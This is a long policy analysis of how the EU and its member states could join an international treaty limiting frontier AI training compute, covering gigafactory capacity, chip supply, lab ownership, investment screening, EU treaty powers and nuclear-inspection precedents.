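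In August 2026, Mistral AI set a target of up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. To finance this capacity, Mistral sells companies multi-year rights to computing time, which it calls European Compute Units. The first buyers include ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that these buyers have paid for or committed to capacity that Mistral has yet to build. Microsoft has also agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

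### Seven European sites and one in Texas

The first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, is in Abilene, Texas, and has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for it. On the EU tender's scale, those chips equal about 1.4 million H100s. The seven gigafactories together must reach the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, less than half as much.

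The seven sites could turn out larger than the minimum. The tender calls for 120 megawatts at a medium site and 150 at a large one, or 930 in total, which at Mistral's density is enough for about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The funding rules also favour bigger sites. A medium site has to spend €2.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €500 million from the EU. At about €52,000 per GB300, the price implied by Mistral's loan, the minimum number of chips would cost under €0.9 billion and bring in less than €150 million of EU money. The EU will therefore spend its whole budget only if consortia build far more than the minimum. The seven sites together would then roughly equal Abilene, some years later.

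The whole programme's €30 billion, including private money, is less than Oracle's reported bill for the Texan chips alone. Private companies are also spending comparable sums in Europe. Google plans to invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028, according to FW.MEDIA's *En Finlande, GOOGLE sécurise le nucléaire qui alimentera son développement dans l’IA* (2026). Mestayer (2026) reported in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* that the cloud company Nebius is putting €8 billion into a single site at Béthune in northern France. An agreement that covered only the gigafactories would therefore miss much of the computing power in Europe.

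### American chips

Every chip on the tender's reference list comes from Nvidia, AMD or Google. The specifications encourage bidders to add European chips in the second phase if they are good enough by then. They put more weight on software and call for a European-controlled system within four years of opening.

To secure the hardware, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the letters are meant to give consortia "seamless access" to chips. Letters of intent are usually not binding, and the companies cannot promise that the US government will allow the exports.

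The United States could therefore limit Europe's computing capacity without any treaty, by refusing to license new chips. Machines already installed would keep working, so a refusal would freeze Europe's capacity at its existing level. A refusal in 2027, before the gigafactories have bought their chips, would do far more damage than one in 2030. For the same reason, a binding promise of chip supplies would be worth more to Europe now than later, and it could be part of an offer.

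### What survives under three kinds of rule

If only training runs were limited, a large gigafactory with the minimum number of chips, all GB300s, would reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. It could repeat Large 4's training in one to two weeks. Under that cap, Europe would lose the large training runs for which the tender reserves undivided blocks of chips, and the open frontier models that the EU wants to support. Most everyday uses could continue. For example, a hospital group that adapted Large 4 with a billion tokens of medical text would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Under the looser cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a large gigafactory could train a single model for about ten months before reaching the limit.

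A rule requiring inspection of all large clusters would not forbid any use, but it would cover a great many machines. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s equals four GB300s on the EU's scale, and Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72. The tender already requires operators to screen all users, including the customers of American cloud companies, and a public body monitors who uses each site. These checks cover who the users are but not how much computing goes into a training run, so inspectors would also need the operating records. The tender requires operators to keep such data out of reach of ineligible countries, including China, so inspectors who reported to Beijing could not see the records unless the EU changed its rules. Defence work would need further protection.

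A treaty would also have to set its own conversion rate between chips. The EU's index gives 22.5% of its weight to 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. At the 16-bit precision common in training, a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s rather than the index's 4.55. Bruyères-le-Châtel would count as 63,000 H100s under the EU's index but 35,000 at 16-bit precision.

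Limiting clusters to 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow every gigafactory at its minimum size, while Abilene would have to split into about 14 separate clusters. Europe would lose little at first, although Mistral could not build its 1.4-gigawatt campus as a single cluster. A limit of 50,000 would be much worse for the EU, since no site could then meet the regulation's definition of a gigafactory, but a cluster of that size could still repeat Large 4's training in under four weeks. Operators could still run models under almost any size limit, because Large 4 fits in one rack and many small clusters can serve users at some extra cost. The limit would have to count linked sites as one cluster. Otherwise operators could get around it with fast connections, which the EU already requires between the parts of a gigafactory that spans several locations.

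| European use | Training cap of 10^24 FLOP | Inspection | Size limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Survives | Survives | Survives, at higher cost |
| Adapting existing models | Small jobs survive | Survives | Survives |
| Training specialised models | Survives below the cap | Survives | Survives, more slowly |
| Training a successor to Large 4 | Ends | Survives | Survives, more slowly |
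| Confidential defence work | Survives below the cap | Needs special protection | Survives |

A training limit needs some inspection to be credible, because the same chips can both train and run models. A cap near the frontier, checked by inspectors whom European governments trust, would probably burden Europe least.

### A bargaining asset or a lobby against limits

More computing capacity could make Europe a stronger negotiating partner, because a promise not to train large models is worth more from a country that could train them. Europe could also offer its sites as supervised clusters for other members of an agreement. But the United States and China have little reason to concede much in exchange for restraint from seven sites that together might match one campus in Texas, especially when the United States controls the supply of chips.

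The opposite argument is that each new site leaves more people with money to lose. Mistral's lenders expect years of service, as do its customers, including the French state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. Banks, builders and telecoms companies will have stakes in the gigafactories, and ministers who have announced a site will want it to open. Political support for building is also strong, and President Emmanuel Macron called for more investment in December 2026.

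Opposition from data centre owners would probably be serious, but it would depend on the rule. Owners sell computing time for inference as well as training, so many of them could accept a training cap if demand for existing models stayed high. Mistral could not accept a strict cap. Almost all owners would oppose a size limit that made equipment they had already paid for unusable.

Timing may matter more than total capacity. Once the consortia sign contracts in 2027, the gigafactories will have owners and creditors, but there will be no working machines to bargain with until late 2028. The EU could reduce this problem by making the second round of funding conditional on operators following any future international compute limit without compensation. Four fifths of the planned EU money is still uncommitted, which gives the EU strong leverage to insist on this condition.

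## Who owns Europe's AI labs

A government can promise restraint only for companies it can bind, and much of the AI research done in Europe belongs to companies based elsewhere. To work out who controls a lab, a negotiator needs to know who owns its shares, which shareholders have votes or vetoes, where its researchers work and who supplies its computing power. The owners, researchers and suppliers are often in different countries.

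### Sales of whole companies

Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Britain was then in the EU, so the sale gave an American company ownership of an EU company that became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The British government did not intervene, and the EU had no common rules on foreign takeovers until 2019.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained two conditions: an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. The headquarters and most of the researchers stayed in London, with Demis Hassabis as chief executive, but Google gained the final say over money, computing power and products. DeepMind's leaders later sought a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, and in 2023 it merged the laboratory with its own research group, Google Brain. In 2025 Google dropped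 its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The 2014 conditions were part of a private agreement, so no government could enforce them. Because the UK has left the EU, an EU promise of restraint would not cover DeepMind's London laboratory.

The American chip company AMD bought Silo AI of Helsinki in 2024 for about $665 million in cash. Silo AI had trained open models for Nordic languages on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland partly funded by the EU. Its Poro model had 34 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which implies about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a fifth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so even a strict cap would have allowed Silo AI to continue this work with the inspectors' approval. In 2025 the Californian software company Workday agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Sana, a Swedish AI company. That purchase matters even less for restraint, because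 Sana makes AI tools for offices and doesn't compete at the frontier.

Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg was once Germany's hope for a rival to OpenAI. It had stopped developing large language models by the time the Canadian company Cohere agreed to buy it in April 2026 (Mukherjee and Ersen, Reuters, 2026). Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company, though the two companies call the deal a merger. The Decoder put the combined company's value at roughly $20 billion. Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl, has the largest German interest and owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha. It has also promised Cohere €500 million in financing, and its cloud service will host the combined company's products, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). If all of that financing became shares at the $20 billion valuation, Schwarz would own about 5% of the combined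 company.

German influence over the combined company has grown since April, when heise online's *AI Collaboration* reported that the Canadians would clearly be in charge and that no fixed rules protected European wishes on sovereignty. The final agreement in September provided for headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and kept Heidelberg as a research centre. It also gave two Aleph Alpha managers senior posts, including chief research officer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

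In November the German government confirmed that it would buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reports that the stake carries far-reaching special rights and that the government is considering a larger one. Cohere promises to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany and to help make it more competitive in AI. The digital ministry did not mention a veto over a later sale. The promises the ministry described all call for more AI work in Germany, while a restraint agreement might require less. Germany could waive those promises, but it would still need Canada's help to stop a training run directed from Toronto.

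### Influence without a purchase

A company can also come under foreign influence through a minority stake, the loss of its staff or dependence on a foreign cloud provider. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Mistral combined cloud services with a €15 million investment that was to convert into shares at the next funding round. At that round's valuation of €5.8 billion, the investment was worth about 0.3% of the company. Britain's competition authority concluded that the partnership did not give Microsoft enough influence to justify a merger investigation.

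The cloud part of the deal was more important. Mistral gained access to Microsoft's computing power for training and a way to sell its models to Microsoft's customers. A laboratory that trains on an American cloud can lose its computing power if Washington orders the provider to cut it off, even if no American owns a share in the laboratory. Mistral has since reduced this dependence by building its own data centres, though it still depends on American chips. Microsoft now rents some of Mistral's capacity in Europe and offers Mistral models in its own products, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026).

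A company can gain a laboratory's abilities by hiring its staff, without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a Californian AI company, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. The European Commission considered this equivalent to a merger but dropped the matter after the member states that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. Hiring on a smaller scale is common in Europe. OpenAI opened an office in Zurich with three researchers from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three the following year. Mistral has also benefited from such moves, since its founders came from DeepMind and Meta.

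### Who owns Mistral

Mistral has sold shares in five main funding rounds. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised the company since its founding, lists the first four as €105 million and €385 million in 2023, €600 million in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025. The fifth, in September 2026, raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion, including the new money, so its investors together bought about 14% of the company.

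Samsung Electronics of South Korea, the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund led Mistral's €3 billion round. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the Scaleup Europe Fund as a fund of roughly €5 billion that the European Commission set up so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. The Swedish investment firm EQT manages it. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists three other investors with links to European states: the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

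| Shareholder | Entry | Estimated share | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders: Mensch, Lample and Lacroix | 2023 | About 7% each | They run the company |
| US funds, including Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and PSG Equity | From 2023 | Not public, probably large | Not public |
| Nvidia | Before 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| ASML | 2025, with €1.3 billion | About 9.5%, plus any shares bought in 2026 | Seat on an advisory committee |
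| Samsung | 2026 | Under 14% | Not public |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | 2026 | Under 14% | Not public |
| Bpifrance, Belfius and Luxembourg | 2023 to 2026 | Not public | Not public |

The estimates for ASML and the founders are based on figures from September 2025, when ASML bought about 11% and Bloomberg estimated that each founder owned at least 8%. The 2026 round reduced every existing holding by about a seventh, unless the holder bought more.

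The combined share of the founders and staff can be estimated from the size of each round. If a company worth €240 million after a round has just raised €105 million, its earlier owners keep 135/240, or 56%. For all five rounds, using the valuations reported at the time and the €468 million of the 2024 round that bought shares, the calculation is:

0.56 × 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.30

The founders and staff therefore own about 30% of Mistral, assuming that they have sold none and that all the money in the other rounds bought new shares. Investors from the first three rounds hold about 43%. American funds led all three rounds, although Europeans also took part.

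Control of Mistral may not match these percentages, because the company is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of French company that can give some shares more votes than others or let a minority investor block certain decisions. ASML's seat is on a committee that advises on strategy and technology, which gives it much less power than a veto would. A negotiator should read Mistral's articles of association, which French companies file in a public register, and ask the French government about the shareholders' agreement, which is normally confidential.

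Manufacturers rather than American venture funds led Mistral's last two funding rounds, as Stanciuc emphasises, but the company still has American investors. BlackRock and Advent joined in 2026, and several of the older US funds invested again. Mistral is a French company in law, with staff and data centres in France, so France can regulate it despite its foreign shareholders. Samsung's minority stake gives the South Korean government no power over Mistral's training runs.

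### How France or the EU could block a sale

French law requires the economy minister's approval before a foreign investor takes control of a French company in a sensitive sector. AI research has counted as a sensitive sector since January 2019. An investor from outside the EU also needs approval to hold more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted company, or 10% in a listed one. The minister can refuse, or approve on conditions such as keeping research in France. A purchase without approval is void, and the buyer can face a large fine.

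France has used this power against American buyers. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment. In 2023 it refused to let Flowserve take over Segault, which makes valves for nuclear submarines. France would very probably also block an American bid for the whole of Mistral.

The thresholds allow foreign ownership to grow gradually. Samsung cannot have reached 25% through the 2026 round, and four unconnected foreign investors could each hold 20% of Mistral without any passing that limit. The law also does not stop an American company from hiring Mistral's researchers one by one, or Mistral from renting American cloud servers.

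The EU has less power than France to stop a foreign takeover. Its 2019 screening regulation lets the Commission and other member states comment on a foreign investment, but the country where the company is based decides. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in the most sensitive technologies, including some AI, but each state would still make the final decision. The Commission can block mergers that harm competition, but it can't block one just to keep a company European, and most AI start-ups have too little revenue to need its approval. If Mistral's owners agreed to sell, the French government would therefore decide whether the company stayed independent.

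These laws would help a restraint agreement indirectly, by keeping a laboratory's owner under the authority of a government that had signed it. They do not limit what a company may train, so France would need a separate law to enforce a compute cap.

### Does foreign ownership make restraint cheaper?

Europe might have less to lose from restraint if foreigners own its AI laboratories. For example, a universal cap would stop Google DeepMind's largest training runs, but Google's shareholders would bear most of the financial loss. Germany no longer has a company of its own near the frontier, so a cap on very large runs would cost it little directly. Finland, which let AMD buy Silo AI in 2024, helped to launch the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. This is only weak evidence for the argument, since the call's signatories gave up very little by signing.

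The opposite effect is also plausible, because governments may protect the last independent laboratory more closely once the others have gone. Mistral and Cohere are the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China, according to BetaKit. Public-sector support for both has grown. The Scaleup Europe Fund and Luxembourg have become Mistral shareholders, and the German government is buying special rights in Cohere. According to BMDS, the German digital ministry, France and Germany also planned to sign a binding agreement with Mistral and the German software company SAP by mid-2026 to bring AI into public administration between 2026 and 2030. Officials who use Mistral's models every day would have a practical reason to oppose a treaty that stopped the company from improving them.

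Scarcity is only one possible cause of this support. AI has become much more useful since 2014, and European governments have become less confident that the United States will keep supplying it. They might have supported Mistral just as strongly even if DeepMind and Silo AI had stayed independent.

For France, the second effect is probably stronger. Foreign investors may own most of Mistral's shares, but the French government most values having a supplier that the US government cannot switch off, and that value doesn't depend on who receives the dividends. The first effect probably matters more for member states without a comparable laboratory, and they may accept limits that France refuses.

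Foreign ownership could also divide the opposition to a treaty. Nvidia and Lightspeed have invested in American frontier laboratories as well as in Mistral. Under a tiered regime, they would lose money on Mistral but could gain on its American rivals, so they would have less reason to oppose it than Mistral's founders or the French state would. A universal cap would hurt both sets of investments.

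### A US-owned laboratory in Paris

Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and Google also employs AI researchers there. Meta's Paris staff did much of the work on LLaMA, a 2023 language model. Two of its authors later co-founded Mistral. The largest version of LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

Suppose such a laboratory designs a frontier model in Paris and trains it in Texas. France can forbid people in France from working on the project, and the EU can keep the finished model off the European market, but only the United States can shut down the Texas data centre or order the parent company to abandon the model. If the training were near Paris, France could stop it directly, but the parent could move the project to California unless the United States had also agreed to the limit. In practice, France and the United States would both have to restrict the laboratory.

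Under a universal cap, the two governments would enforce the same limit. A tiered regime would need a rule for deciding which country's limit applies, and the obvious choices all cause trouble:

- If the location of the chips decides, Meta's researchers in Paris can keep building frontier models on computers in Texas, while Mistral's researchers cannot train one at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral's staff could then join an American employer without leaving Paris.
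- If the nationality of the parent company decides, an American company can train a frontier model on French soil while Mistral may not. No French government is likely to accept that.
- If the place of work decides, American companies have to move their frontier researchers out of France, and many of the French ones would probably go with them.

A combined rule would be fairer. France would apply the limit to all large clusters on its territory and to everyone who works there, whoever owns the employer. American companies could continue frontier research at home but not do in France what Mistral had promised not to do. France would still lose researchers to the United States, and a tiered offer would have to compensate it for that.

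## Who can sign for Europe

Europe would probably negotiate as a bloc on civil AI and as separate states on military AI. The EU has wide powers to make treaties about products it already regulates, which include AI, but almost none over its members' armed forces and intelligence services. A restraint agreement covering every large training run would need signatures from both the EU and its member states. A European promise that excluded military runs might not be worth much to the United States or China.

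### When the EU can conclude a treaty alone

The member states have given the EU its powers in two founding treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Under Article 216 TFEU, the EU may make an agreement with other countries if the founding treaties or a binding EU act provide for it, if the EU needs it to achieve one of its objectives, or if it is likely to affect common EU rules. Article 3(2) TFEU sets out when this power is exclusive, including when an agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Member states may not sign agreements in these cases unless the EU authorises them.

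That principle comes from a 1971 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in a dispute over an agreement on lorry crews' working hours. The Court held that once the member states had adopted common rules, none of them could make commitments to non-member countries that affected those rules. Later judgments extended this to agreements in areas that common rules already largely cover, even if the rules don't cover everything in the agreement.

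The AI Act sets common rules, so a treaty limit on the models that companies may sell in Europe would clearly be for the EU to sign. It is less clear who would sign a cap on training. The Act mostly governs AI that someone puts on the market or into use, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. France could therefore argue that the Act leaves training to the member states. The Commission could answer that the Act already imposes duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, who must report a model within two weeks of knowing that it will cross that threshold, which may be before training ends. A treaty that banned all training above 10^24 FLOP would leave those rules with no new models to apply to. The Commission probably has the better argument, but only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

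Article 218 TFEU sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations. The Council, in which ministers from the 27 governments vote, authorises them and names the negotiator.
2. When the text is ready, the Council authorises the EU's signature.
3. The European Parliament votes on whether to consent, which most important agreements require.
4. The Council concludes the agreement, which then binds the EU institutions and all member states.

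The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a decision takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. France has about 15% and Germany about 19%, so even together they would need two more governments to block one. Legally, the other members could outvote France on a treaty that stopped Mistral from training its next model.

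France could still delay the treaty. Any member state can ask the Court whether the EU has the power to conclude an agreement. If the Court finds that it does not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the text changes. The Court took 22 months to answer such a question about a trade agreement with Singapore. At the usual pace of AI progress, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 26 points in 22 months, which is more than the gap between Mistral's Large 4 and today's record.

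### National security, foreign policy and mixed agreements

Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", but the Court reads this narrowly. In 2020 it held that a government cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. The French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net had brought that case over orders to telecoms companies to keep their customers' data. By the same reasoning, France could not remove Mistral's commercial training from EU law by calling the company strategic. The EU would have no say, however, over a training run that the French armed forces carried out themselves.

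The Council decides foreign and security policy by unanimity under Articles 24 and 31 TEU, so one government can block a decision, though it can also abstain and let the others go ahead. The procedure for a treaty depends on its main purpose. If a restraint agreement mainly regulated the safety of commercial AI, a qualified majority would probably be enough, even if it also had security benefits. If its main purpose was to prevent war between great powers, each of the 27 governments could have a veto. Anyone drafting an offer therefore needs to state its aims carefully.

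When an agreement goes beyond the EU's own powers, the EU and its member states can both join it. Lawyers call this a mixed agreement. Each member state ratifies it under its own constitution, usually by a parliamentary vote. In Belgium, the regional parliaments vote too.

### What Brussels could sign and what only the capitals could

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that serves both hospitals and the army stays under the Act. This exclusion would divide a restraint agreement roughly as follows.

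| Promise in the agreement | Who could make it for Europe |
|---|---|
| Limits on AI models sold in the EU | The EU alone |
| Restrictions on imports of AI services | The EU alone, as part of trade policy |
| Cap on civil training runs | Probably the EU alone, but member states could contest this |
| Inspection of commercial clusters | Probably the EU, with help from national authorities |
| Sanctions on countries outside the agreement | The EU, by unanimity |
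| Limits on military and intelligence training runs | Each member state |
| Treating dangerous AI research as an armed attack | Each member state |

The middle-power coalition would be especially hard for the EU to join as a single member, because any one EU government could veto the escalating sanctions the coalition relies on.

The division between civil and military use would also weaken a limit on compute. Suppose the French defence ministry rents part of Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel and trains a model on classified documents with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's proposed cap. An agreement signed only by the EU would not forbid the run. The Act would apply if Mistral later sold the same model to banks, but by then the training would be finished. An inspector who measured the computing time could not tell a military run from a civil one, because the chips do the same arithmetic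 for both. France could also refuse to explain, because Article 346 TFEU allows a member state to withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests.

### The precedent of the AI convention

The EU has already joined one AI treaty without its member states. The treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. In November 2022, EU ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). Under the decision's reasoning, the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that it could affect common EU rules, so the EU's power was exclusive and only the EU should become a party.

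In June 2024, the European Commission asked for permission to sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (*Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing*, 2024). On 28 August, 24 governments voted in favour and three abstained. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová signed in Vilnius on 5 September (EEAS, *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention*, 2024). The United States and the United Kingdom were also among the first signatories, but no individual EU member state was (Agence Europe, *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*). The European Parliament consented in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU signed less than two years after receiving its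 mandate, and the Parliament voted more than three years after the mandate.

Even this mild treaty started a dispute about who speaks for Europe. All 27 member states belong to the Council of Europe and would have had 27 votes in the body that oversees the convention if they had joined separately, whereas the EU joining alone might have had only one. The Council of the EU's decision therefore told the Commission to seek 27 votes for the EU and, if that failed, to propose that member states join as well. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024), France said it would be "particularly vigilant" about this. If neither solution worked, France would consider the EU's general interest poorly defended and examine its next steps. The Commission promised only to strive for the 27 votes and otherwise to consider "other appropriate courses of action". Portugal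 disputed the legal basis, arguing that the EU and its members shared the relevant powers, especially over matters that the AI Act leaves out.

The convention suggests that the Commission would negotiate the civil part of a restraint agreement, with France allowing this but watching closely. But the member states gave up very little in 2024, since the EU is implementing the convention through laws it already had. A compute cap would go well beyond those laws, so more governments would have a reason to share Portugal's view. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) also repeats that ministers will assess the division of powers afresh for each future agreement on AI, which leaves them free to decide differently next time.

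France would probably care even more about its vote in a body that set compute limits. If the EU were the only European party to a treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares drafted, France would have to give up its guaranteed council seat or share it with 26 other governments. So an offer that suited the Commission could be much less attractive to France.

### Two kinds of nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspections are a closer precedent, because foreign officials enter sensitive sites. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1957 and shares its institutions with the EU, although it is legally separate. Its inspectors work for the Commission and check civil nuclear material in every member state, including France. Under Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, they may not inspect material that is being prepared for defence purposes or is already at a military site.

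When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Euratom's non-nuclear members did not want IAEA inspectors to replace Euratom's or repeat their work. The NPT allowed states to accept inspections "either individually or together", and Euratom's non-nuclear members chose to do so together. Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a joint agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in April 1973, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193. Under the agreement, Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and inspects the sites, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own inspections. Countries that later joined the EU came under the same agreement.

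France made a separate arrangement. It had nuclear weapons and stayed outside the NPT until 1992, in large part because of its view of unequal treaties. In 1978 it signed INFCIRC/290, a voluntary agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that took effect in 1981. France chooses which civil material to offer for inspection, and the IAEA decides how much of it to inspect.

This history suggests that Germany and most other members would accept AI inspections if a European inspectorate carried out most of them. It could replace the American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft. The EU would have to pass a law to create it, because the Commission's current powers under the AI Act concern models and their developers more than the buildings where training takes place.

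France would probably ask for separate terms again, but its case is weaker than in 1978 because it has no frontier model today, whereas it had the bomb when the NPT was written. A voluntary offer would also work badly for AI. A single site like Bruyères-le-Châtel, if left off France's list, could perform 10^24 operations in about a day, breaking a strict cap before anyone noticed. Outside governments could more easily accept French exceptions for military secrets if inspectors could still measure the total computing time at every large site.

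Joint inspections also took a long time to arrange. INFCIRC/193 took effect in February 1977, more than eight years after the NPT opened for signature, and Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands did not ratify the NPT until 1975. In September 1998, Euratom and its non-nuclear members signed a protocol giving the IAEA wider access to information and sites, but it took effect only in April 2004, after all of them had completed their own approval procedures. A similar delay would do far more harm in AI.

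### Who signed in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, different groups of Europeans signed two political declarations that called for closer control of frontier models. The first list of signatories to the September Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, includes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and leaders from seven other EU countries, but none from France. In November, Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, which France signed with Finland and the Netherlands. The longer list of signatories in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes neither Germany nor the Commission.

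| Signatory | Call for Control, first list (September) | Paris Call (November) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Finland and the Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Spain | Yes | No |
| The other 18 EU members | No | No |

France's absence from the signatories in September does not prove that it opposed the principle, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned at the time. Later reports name France as a signatory, which a negotiator should confirm on the current Finnish list. The version of the Paris text on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page also cites the September call as useful groundwork.

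Lists like these change quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and invites others to join, while the Dutch list, published a day later, has nine. Germany may simply not have had time to approve the text. It does work closely with France on the subject. According to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*, the two countries have agreed that their national AI safety institutes will cooperate, and that agreement is also between national governments, without the EU.

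The lists are better evidence about procedure than about policy. Each leader decided separately. If the EU had had a common position, the Commission and the two largest member states would probably have signed the same texts. The nine EU countries on at least one list have a little over half of the EU's population. Even if all nine supported a binding treaty, they would need at least six more governments for a qualified majority.

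Von der Leyen's signature also does not commit the EU by itself. In 2016 the Court annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Commission had not first got the Council's approval. A binding treaty would require the full procedure under Article 218.

EU governments have only begun to work out a common position. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the UN General Assembly in September that the UN should play a central role in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) reports that he listed international cooperation on AI governance among the aims of the leaders' 13 November meeting in Dublin. The meeting was their first in-depth discussion of AI,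 and they gave priority to competitiveness. Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) describes member states still fighting over how much to spend on it in the next EU budget. Costa said the EU would return to AI governance in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

### The split over the nuclear ban treaty

The EU has divided much more sharply over a binding treaty on national defence, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright for every party. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and Sweden were among the 122 countries that voted for its text in July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it, and the other 22 countries then in the EU, including France and Germany, did not take part. Of the EU's members, only Austria, Ireland and Malta have since joined the treaty.

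All three are outside NATO, and nearly every EU country that belonged to the alliance boycotted the talks. Because its members disagreed, the EU could not take a common position on the ban. The same could happen with a restraint agreement if Washington opposed it and NATO members came to see it as a test of loyalty to the United States.

So far, AI has not divided Europe along that line. Ireland and the Netherlands took opposite sides in 2017, yet both signed the Call for Control, while Austria and Malta were not on its first list of signatories. One reason is probably that the call did not commit its signatories to anything burdensome. Another is that NATO relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence and does not yet rely on frontier models in the same way, though that may change.

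### The Union alone, a mixed agreement or a core group

If the EU alone joined a restraint agreement, a qualified majority could bind all 27 countries and the Commission could enforce the limits with fines. This would be the simplest arrangement for outsiders, but it would fail at the first suspicion about a military site. For the AI convention, the Council instructed the Commission not to discuss or take any position on national-security activities. Under a similar instruction, the Commission could not reply if China asked about an unexplained run at a French defence laboratory.

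An EU-only format also requires a treaty that organisations can join. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is open only to states, so the EU could not become a party, and the Council had to authorise the member states to ratify it in the EU's interest.

A mixed agreement could cover civil and military AI, but one national or regional parliament could hold it up for years. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing of CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017, yet by 2025 about ten member states, including France, had not ratified it. Provisional application could also let the civil part of a restraint agreement take effect early, but the military part, which would matter most to other powers, would remain unsettled.

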